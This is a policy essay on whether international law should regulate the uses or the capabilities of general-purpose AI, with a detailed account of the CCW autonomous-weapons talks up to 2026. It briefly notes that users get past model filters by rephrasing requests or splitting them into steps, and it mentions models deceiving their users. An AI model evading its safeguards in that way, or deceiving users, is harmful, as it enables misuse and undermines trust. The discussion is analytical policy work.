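# Regulating uses versus capabilities of general-purpose AI in international law

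## The two kinds of rule and where each can apply

International law can limit artificial intelligence (AI) through use-based or capability-based rules. A use-based rule forbids or sets conditions on what people do with a system, whatever its capabilities. A capability-based rule applies to any system that can do certain things, even if its owner doesn't intend to use it that way. For example, a treaty that made it illegal to design a nerve agent with the help of AI would be use-based, and every model would stay legal. If the treaty instead outlawed any model able to design a nerve agent, a drug company that kept such a model for honest research would be in breach.

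A capability-based rule that applies before a system exists is usually a development rule, which governs building or training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Their text would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI. The drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing.

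### Why one model serves a hospital, a hacker and an army

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The idea entered regulation through the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The Act's definition covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A frontier model is a general-purpose model with capabilities at or near the highest level at the time.

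The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose AI model. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The result is, in effect, a large file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and copying the file costs next to nothing compared with making the model.

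Most people use a model through a system that a company has built around it and never handle the file of weights directly. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing to the model GPT-5. Some systems also have filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate from the weights, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them.

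The weights of a general-purpose model don't determine what it is used for. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to help with medical diagnosis, which an army could adapt to triage battlefield casualties. A customer-support model could likewise do intelligence analysis. Finding a flaw in software is also the same task whether the aim is to repair it or to break in. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

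Technology with both peaceful and harmful or military applications is usually called dual-use, but the term's legal meaning varies between regimes. CFG's policy brief *Double-edged tech* takes a civilian-and-military definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. The brief contrasts this with an American rule on pathogen research, under which "dual-use" extends to work that might affect public health, crops or the environment. A drafter who writes "dual-use AI" without defining it has therefore not settled the scope of the rule. A worse problem is that nearly every capable general-purpose model fits the description, so the term does not separate the dangerous models from the rest.

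### The points in a model's life

A rule has to apply to somebody doing something at some moment. For a general-purpose model there are six main candidates.

| Stage | What happens | Who could break a rule here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer creates the weights, or alters them by further training | The original developer, or a later one who modifies the model |
| Possession | Someone holds the weights, whether or not they run them | Developer, buyer, state agency, thief |
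| Release | A developer opens the model to others, by publishing the weights or by selling access to a copy it keeps | The developer |
| Transfer | A holder passes the weights to a particular recipient, perhaps abroad | The sender, and sometimes the recipient |
| Deployment | An organisation puts a system built on the model into service | The organisation that runs the system |
| Use | A person gives the system a task and acts on the result | The user |

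These stages overlap, and a developer may return to training long after release. The distinctions still matter because a rule at one stage can miss conduct at another. A ban on release would not stop developers from deploying a system internally for their own staff. A ban on training would not cover a thief who steals finished weights, though a ban on possession would. A rule for one developer can also miss what another does. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) separates the "upstream" company that builds a model from the "downstream" ones that modify it, and recommends that rules on upstream developers include some duty to reduce the risks from later modification. Without that duty, an upstream company could comply fully while a downstream one undid its precautions.

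The stage at which a rule applies is a separate choice from whether it targets use or capability. In biological weapons law, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of such weapons. The 1972 convention prohibits their development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Under the convention, whether someone may hold a germ still depends on their purpose. An AI treaty could copy that structure and forbid anyone to train a model for weapons work. This rule would apply as early as any other rule on development, but it would cover a weapons laboratory and not a company whose general-purpose model happened to acquire the same capability.

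### How a treaty reaches a company

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the agreement that governs how treaties work, a treaty creates obligations only for states that consent to it. Treaties ordinarily don't bind private companies, since companies are not parties to them. For a treaty's rules to apply to an AI developer, the state with authority over that developer must pass its own law, with penalties.

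Weapons treaties usually require states to enforce the treaty's bans domestically. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit. According to the OPCW, which oversees the convention, states must pass laws forbidding individuals and companies to do anything the convention prohibits, and must name a national authority to liaise with the OPCW.

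Many states are slow to pass the national laws a treaty requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By 31 July 2025, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of its 193 parties had laws covering the basic set of measures, which includes penalties and the power to prosecute offences committed abroad. Another 36 had laws covering part of the set. The remaining 27 had passed nothing or had not reported doing so. The states report this information themselves, and only nine of the 27 answered the organisation's latest request for it.

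Gaps of this kind would hurt a ban on a use of AI more than a rule on its development. A small number of developers train the most capable models, so a development rule needs working law first in the few countries where those developers and their chips are. A ban on a use has to be law almost everywhere, because people use the models almost everywhere. The development rule's advantage may not last, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else reached the same point.

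Before any of this, states have to agree on a text. Some forums work by consensus, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Any of its 128 parties can block an agreement by objecting (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In November 2026 a majority there wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). States choose whether to require consensus when they set up a forum. Amendments to the Biological Weapons Convention take effect once a majority of parties accept them, and then only for the states that have accepted. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives control to a small council, at first just the United States and China, so that the agreement can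 be changed quickly.

### One aim, four rules

One possible aim of regulation is that AI must not help make biological weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Suppose a company trains a model in January, and tests in March show that it could give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. In June the company publishes the model's weights and opens a paid service running the same model. In December a customer uses the service to work on a biological weapon.

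A ban on use might read: "No person shall use an AI system to develop or acquire a biological weapon." The customer breaks this rule in December by using the model for that purpose, and the company never breaks it. The ban also adds less than it seems to, because the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention must already prohibit the weapons work itself, whatever tools people use. It might add an earlier offence, which a prosecutor could charge based on the requests alone, before any pathogen exists.

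Suppose the drafters write instead: "No developer shall release a model able to give substantial help in making a biological weapon." The company is then in breach in June, when it releases the model, even if nobody ever asks a harmful question. It would have complied if it had kept the model for its own staff. Finding a breach depends on the tests in March, which are weak evidence for a legal finding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is different from enabling a non-expert to build a weapon.

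Under a ban on training, the breach occurs in January, before anyone knows what the model can do. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a developer might discover only in March that it had broken the law two months before. Drafters get around this by replacing the ability with something measurable in advance, most often the amount of computation. The breach then occurs when the training run passes the limit. However, computation is a poor proxy for dangerous abilities, since the limit covers a large model with no skill in biology but not a small one built only for biology. Drafters could instead require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data, which developers can already do to some extent. A company would break that rule by starting to train on unfiltered data, regardless of the finished model's abilities.

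The last version puts a duty on providers, the companies that run models for other people: "Every provider shall block requests for help in making a biological weapon." The company breaches this rule in December, when its service answers the customer, who breaches nothing. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so a strict duty to block every such request would sooner or later put most providers in breach. A company can meet a duty of effort, such as maintaining reasonable filters, and would breach it on the day it opened the service without them. Neither wording helps if the December user has downloaded the weights and runs them at home, because then no provider stands between the user and the model.

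### Rules between the two ends

The duty to block requests is hard to classify because it targets a use but binds a company that intends no harm, and a sensible drafter would impose it only where the model could give real help. Many rules similarly fall between purely use-based and purely capability-based rules, which are the ends of a range. Existing treaties draw on both. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans making and using chemical weapons and also restricts trade in listed chemicals.

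Some people argue that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a careful version of this argument, in which rules on general-purpose systems end up broad but shallow because much of the risk depends on where someone deploys the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies a weakness in regulating only uses. If an AI agent committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, and the model's developer might face no consequences. The same paper observes that many "use-based" regimes are in practice preventive, imposing duties before anyone has done harm, which already brings them closer to regulating the system. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, treats rules on frontier developers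 as a complement to rules at the point of use, on the ground that developers can judge their systems' capabilities better than most customers can. That seems right for biological weapons, where much of the danger lies in the knowledge the model contains. It is less persuasive for harms such as unfair hiring, which depend heavily on how an employer uses the system.

Proposed AI treaties focus on development, but many also regulate later stages. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Many would also use test results to decide whether a developer may continue training or deploy the model. Even a plain ban on training can lead to rules on use. *The Closing Window* (2026), which starts from the draft by Scher and colleagues,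 considers what would follow if someone built a catastrophically dangerous model despite the ban. Inspectors would have to monitor what people ran on their chips, even on small clusters able to run the dangerous model. They would either look for forbidden work, such as biological weapons development, or check that the chips ran only approved models.

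## What the autonomous weapons talks show

States have been trying since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to agree on rules for one AI capability, the ability of a weapon to find and attack a target by itself. Delegates had to decide whether to define such a weapon by what it can do, what its makers built it for, or how soldiers use it. In September 2026 they defined it mainly by what it can do, but the prohibitions they drafted alongside that definition mostly concern use.

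### Why autonomy was hard to define

Many warships carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Radar detects an object, software tracks it and predicts its path, and a computer aims the barrel. In one mode a sailor approves each shot, and in another the gun fires by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a supervised automatic mode, because some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond. Switching modes changes the sailor's role, but the gun and nearly all its software stay the same.

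A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to hit, has to navigate, recognise objects in a camera image and keep a moving object in view. A civilian drone that follows and films a cyclist does all of this too. The munition has a warhead, but much of the software in the two machines could be the same. Whether the munition attacks by itself may depend only on a setting that makes it wait for an operator's approval.

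Every obvious definition therefore covers too much or too little. A definition based on the software would cover civilian drones, and one based on the absence of a human at the moment of attack would cover old-fashioned mines. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), China's delegate said in September 2026 that since the First World War, armies have had passively activated weapons whose operators cannot know in advance when they will go off. The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the exact wording is uncertain. A definition based on the designer's purpose would let a manufacturer sell a weapon as "supervised" even if the buyer could turn the supervision off. Arms-control scholars would say the weapon has low distinguishability, meaning that an outsider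 can't easily tell the forbidden version from the permitted one.

*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that most definitions now describe a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. But "select" is vague. Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer, argues that selecting a target takes many stages, each narrowing the pool of candidates by another criterion. An officer who restricts a drone to one valley and one type of vehicle has already done part of the selecting, so even a highly autonomous weapon doesn't do all of it.

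American policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who chooses the target. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch, but the Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because a human operator has chosen the "individual targets or specific target groups" it may strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Pentagon's directive covers more than use. The text that Scharre (2023) annotated also applies to the design and development of guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

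### A definition by capability

The CCW's parties called an informal meeting of experts in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They later set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2018, after a week of negotiations, 88 states recommended only that the talks continue, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*.

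In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This let delegates draft the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing that there would be one. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

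Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25 of that report, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the Chair read out the understandings behind this paragraph, which the United Nations transcript records. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A system's intended purpose and primary function make no difference. The group considered delegations' proposals for wording based on these two tests but did not adopt them.

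The choice matters for weapons such as the ship's gun. Its makers built it to stop missiles, so a test of primary function might well exclude it. But a gun that can hit a missile can probably also hit an aircraft with people on board, so a test of capability might include it.

How soldiers use a weapon still affects whether the definition covers it. Under subparagraph (a), the definition covers a system if people have given it only a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such targets. It does not cover the system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The Chair explained that this phrase means a grouping that personnel have identified, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon selects targets itself. Earlier that week, Norway's delegate had said that a convoy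 of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, for example, would be a specific group, but three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not.

This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Chair's statement that capability is what matters. A drone that can hunt for tanks by itself still has that ability when its crew selects a particular tank. On a natural reading, the same drone is an autonomous weapon system in some attacks but not others. A government buying such drones could not tell from the machine alone whether every use would fall under the rules.

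Several delegations also thought the exclusion left a gap. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland's delegate said that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon flies. A crew might correctly identify a military truck and launch, but civilians might climb into the truck an hour later. Brazil proposed that the operator should also have to determine the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore objected that an operator can only anticipate those circumstances, not determine them in advance, because the weather may change and the enemy may move.

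### "Can" or "to"

On 31 August the Chair suggested describing components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage" a target. The United Kingdom wanted "can" before those verbs. Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa supported "can" the next day, while Israel preferred "to".

Israel argued that "to" more clearly ties the components to the functions that characterise the system. A camera on a patrol drone can help identify a target, even if the drone's makers installed it to help the drone avoid trees. Under "to", a government could argue that the camera and the drone's weapon don't operate together for the purpose of attacking. The word "can" would make that purpose irrelevant. Ireland opposed an even narrower phrase, "designed to", and called it another loophole. The final wording, "is capable of", has the meaning that supporters of "can" wanted.

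The word also helped to settle a dispute over lethality. South Korea and Greece wanted the definition to mention lethal force. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones. New Zealand suggested that if the definition mentioned lethality, the group should record that it refers to what the weapon is capable of, since a particular use might only injure someone or damage an object. The adopted paragraph refers to loss of life, and the Chair's recorded understanding applies "is capable of" to that phrase too. A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when its operator uses it only to destroy an empty vehicle.

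A drafter can reuse the phrase in AI rules, but Sari's article describes a drawback. Earlier drafts required the technological components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The Chair said that the new wording, "operating together", conveys the same meaning and that delegations are less likely to interpret it differently. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. The combination that makes up the weapon is then not fixed, and it may not be possible to identify it beforehand.

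Sari argues that the word "capable", read literally, could cover individual sensors and analysis programs merely because they might contribute to an attack. States might then have to give them the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires for new weapons. Sari does not think this wide scope is necessarily a flaw, but says it is unclear whether states intended it. South Africa's statement on 1 September suggests that at least one state did. Its delegate welcomed the new wording because it reflects functions that systems carry out together with "a broader set of systems and capabilities".

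General-purpose AI makes the problem larger. A model sold as an image-analysis service and used to sort drone footage for analysts could become a component of a weapon system once its output feeds into an attack, and its developer might not know. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Paragraph 25 may end up applying to that wider field whether or not delegates planned it.

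### Prohibitions on use

A definition forbids nothing by itself. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft as it stood on 18 December, contained three prohibitions on using or attacking with lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS):

- Nobody may use a system that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot for some other reason comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.
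- Nobody may use a system whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires.
- Nobody may direct an attack by such a system at civilians or civilian objects.

All three prohibitions restrict conduct in war, so an army could build and store a weapon with unpredictable effects without breaking any of them. The draft also covered earlier stages, since states were to consider the prohibitions in design and development and review the legality of new systems. It also called for limits on where, for how long and against what types of target a system may operate, and for some means of deactivating it in time.

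Another clause would have extended the rules beyond use by having states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL", with a small exception for training and countermeasures. It became paragraph 34 in the draft of July 2026, and the Chair deleted it on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, the reason was that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia said it would have welcomed some treatment of transfers, including the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer.

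The deletion removed the clearest development rule in the text, though the rule would have been weak because it applied only to weapons that could never be used lawfully. Most weapons have some lawful use, even if only against a warship far out at sea. The test would be nearly useless for general-purpose models, which always have lawful uses. An AI treaty that copied this clause would need a different test.

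The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, wanted stricter rules than those in the July draft. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

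The ICRC's reasons concern mistakes that a machine is likely to make. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at serious risk. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire such weapons. For weapons aimed at objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target during that journey but regains its protection afterwards, and a weapon already launched may not register the change. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object before the strike.

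The proposed ban would apply to systems "designed or used" to target people, so it would cover uses that a pure design test would miss. A soldier who sets an anti-vehicle weapon to hunt people would break the rule. If the manufacturer designed the weapon to hunt people, the breach would occur during development, but this could be hard to prove because software that recognises people is common in civilian products.

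Neither addition was among the main changes the Chair described on 3 September. The December rolling text had already included the limit to military objects among the measures states "should" take, but the limit was gone by July. Before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and that references to control and human judgement should not be read as new legal standards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

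### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide whether to negotiate. Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol (an additional treaty attached to the CCW) by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

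The plan shrank over the last two days, according to Løvold's account of the conference. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under a version from about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

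States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The work will run until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Any one state can still block a binding protocol at the end.

### Did shared software cause the deadlock?

The technology may partly explain why states have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons. If harmless and dangerous systems run on the same software, states can't say what they are banning and so can't agree to ban it. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that the experts were still in "technical debates" over what counts as an autonomous weapon as late as September 2025. Arguments over the paragraph on this question took up much of the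 final session a year later.

But disagreement over a definition does not appear to have been the main obstacle to negotiations. The group agreed on one in paragraph 25 on 4 September, and the conference still failed eleven weeks later. The disputes that Løvold describes were about whether to negotiate at all and whether the result would be binding. Similarly, the Chair deleted the manufacturing clause because of the word "shall", and did not cite any difficulty in identifying the weapons. Ireland had told the group that trying to perfect the definition before negotiations began was futile.

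States may have accepted paragraph 25 only because little depended on it. The Chair called it a working characterisation, and Türkiye accepted it as descriptive. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations. The definition might have failed if a ban on production had depended on it, but the talks did not get far enough to test this.

The consensus rule better explains how the majority lost. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, complained of "the minority rule" two years before the conference, and UNA-UK had described the same pattern in 2018. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because the CCW has five protocols, including one that banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Consensus only blocks a treaty if some party is determined to stop it, and the rule doesn't explain why some parties were determined to stop this one.

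Military value is an obvious reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that autonomous weapons could keep working where an enemy has jammed communications, and that American policy does not prohibit them. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that such weapons, under proper controls, can improve compliance with the law of war, and that a ban would therefore be counterproductive. Russia's delegate similarly told a preparatory meeting in September that the weapons had big advantages and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

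These statements don't prove that military value drove Russia's vote. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations "of any kind", which would also fit a government that opposed any new treaty. Türkiye was reluctant too, like Russia and the United States, and said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* offers a different explanation, that a "ban or bust" view of the talks hides points on which states already agree. That view may have slowed earlier sessions, but in November the majority gave up one demand after another and still could not get Russia to accept the word "negotiate".

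Opposition to binding limits, backed by a veto, therefore explains the deadlock better than shared software does. The software better explains why the text's definition is so broad and why it needs an exclusion for targets that people have chosen themselves. Drafters of a rule on general-purpose AI should expect both problems. Moving to a forum that decides by majority would remove the veto, and rules on AI weapons have plenty of support outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But a treaty on frontier models without the United States would leave out many of the companies that build them.

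## Choosing what the rule attaches to

A rule on AI can attach to a use, to a capability or to the company that develops the system. Drafters can compare rules by who could detect a breach, how early they could detect it, and how much lawful activity the rule would cover. Research on older weapons treaties helps mainly with the question of who can detect a breach. The debate over general-purpose AI since 2023 has mostly been about timing and the burden on lawful activity.

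### What weapons treaties depended on

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the success or failure of arms control to two features of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily inspectors can tell military activity from civilian. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions need separate production, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how quickly an owner could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector who checks one weapon also learns about much else. For example, inspectors who visited a civilian drone factory to confirm that it made no armed drones could also learn how many other military drones the country could produce in a war.

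States need closer inspections when outsiders can't tell military from civilian activity, but close inspections reveal too much sensitive information when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They classified 24 weapons technologies as 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time. The table shows examples.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
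|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreement possible with little or no inspection: warships, combat aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | Dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, later space technology |

Of the five cases in the dead zone, only one produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Five is a small sample, and states may have had other reasons not to limit motor vehicles, one of the five. Technologies that moved from one category to another provide better evidence.

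In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both kinds of facility. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better spy satellites also helped, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate pointed to physical differences between the missiles and the space rockets. In contrast, peaceful and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

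AI is not among the 24 technologies because the study covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, not technologies that only enable them. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless predict in their conclusion that military AI will fall in the dead zone, because its purpose will be hidden in software and it will be part of so many other systems that states will refuse to let inspectors examine it. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, though they acknowledge that a response would then come only after the damage.

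This prediction assumes that a treaty has to separate military AI from civilian AI, but drafters can draw the line elsewhere. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several Cold War treaties banned or limited whole classes of missile, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. They suggest that states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could similarly ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. A limit on very large training runs could likewise be checked without knowing what the finished model is for. Breaches of such rules are easier to see, but this usually requires the rules to cover more than the drafters were worried about.

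Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of arms control depends on its desirability and feasibility. Control is more desirable when a weapon has less military value and when states think it is more horrible or destabilising. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have given up chemical weapons more readily because chemical weapons are less useful. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check that others do, and how many countries have to agree. States can also break a rule by accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, and the restraint that both sides had shown in bombing cities soon collapsed. Fear of retaliation in kind seems to matter more than whether an agreement is legally binding.

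Complete bans have also survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Lamberth and Scharre, however, compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. Any realistic rule therefore has to single out particular applications, though it can ban those applications completely. It also has to leave states a workable alternative. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried at first to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

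### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email may urge someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as a colleague's email might. The harm lies in the attachment, which the model doesn't have, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are also about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. For most misuse, they want defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners.

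On this view, a treaty could both forbid certain uses and oblige states to build defences. For example, states could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI.

Rules on models also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a word processor, who can't ensure that nobody uses the product for harm. If the law made such developers liable for that harm, Howard argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build general-purpose tools. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if AI did become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, rules on development could leave it in so few hands that the imbalance of power would itself destroy society.

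In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and then paid access to capable models. They cite the history of encryption as a warning. The American government imposed export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

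The argument has limits. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's biology example is also dated. In 2024 they wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. A year later, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices with that work. Their essay is also mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to other failures. If a model deceives its own user, there is nobody to punish under a ban on harmful uses.

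### The case for regulating capabilities

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) was an early statement of the opposite view. It argued that dangerous abilities can arise in a model without the developer predicting or detecting them, which makes harm after deployment even harder to prevent. Models also spread quickly, so an unnoticed ability could soon reach criminals and hostile governments. No regulator controls these actors, so a ban on uses would not restrain them. The paper therefore called for regulation to begin during development and continue through deployment and later modification.

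Models have since spread much as they feared. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the internet forum 4chan. Open equivalents of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can recall it the way a car maker recalls faulty cars, because the car maker knows roughly where the cars are.

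Another expected benefit of rules on large developers was early warning. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators could track which companies were scaling up pre-training, roughly predict the next model's abilities, and prepare for them without burdening users. The warning is less reliable when companies improve their models in other ways, and Caputo already saw evidence that they were shifting to those methods.

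The hardest objection to rules on capabilities is that they can't work for long. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. But Toner thinks opponents of controls are wrong to end the argument there, because the danger remains. The delay before a capability spreads is an "adaptation buffer", time to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think tests before deployment could give defenders more time to prepare.

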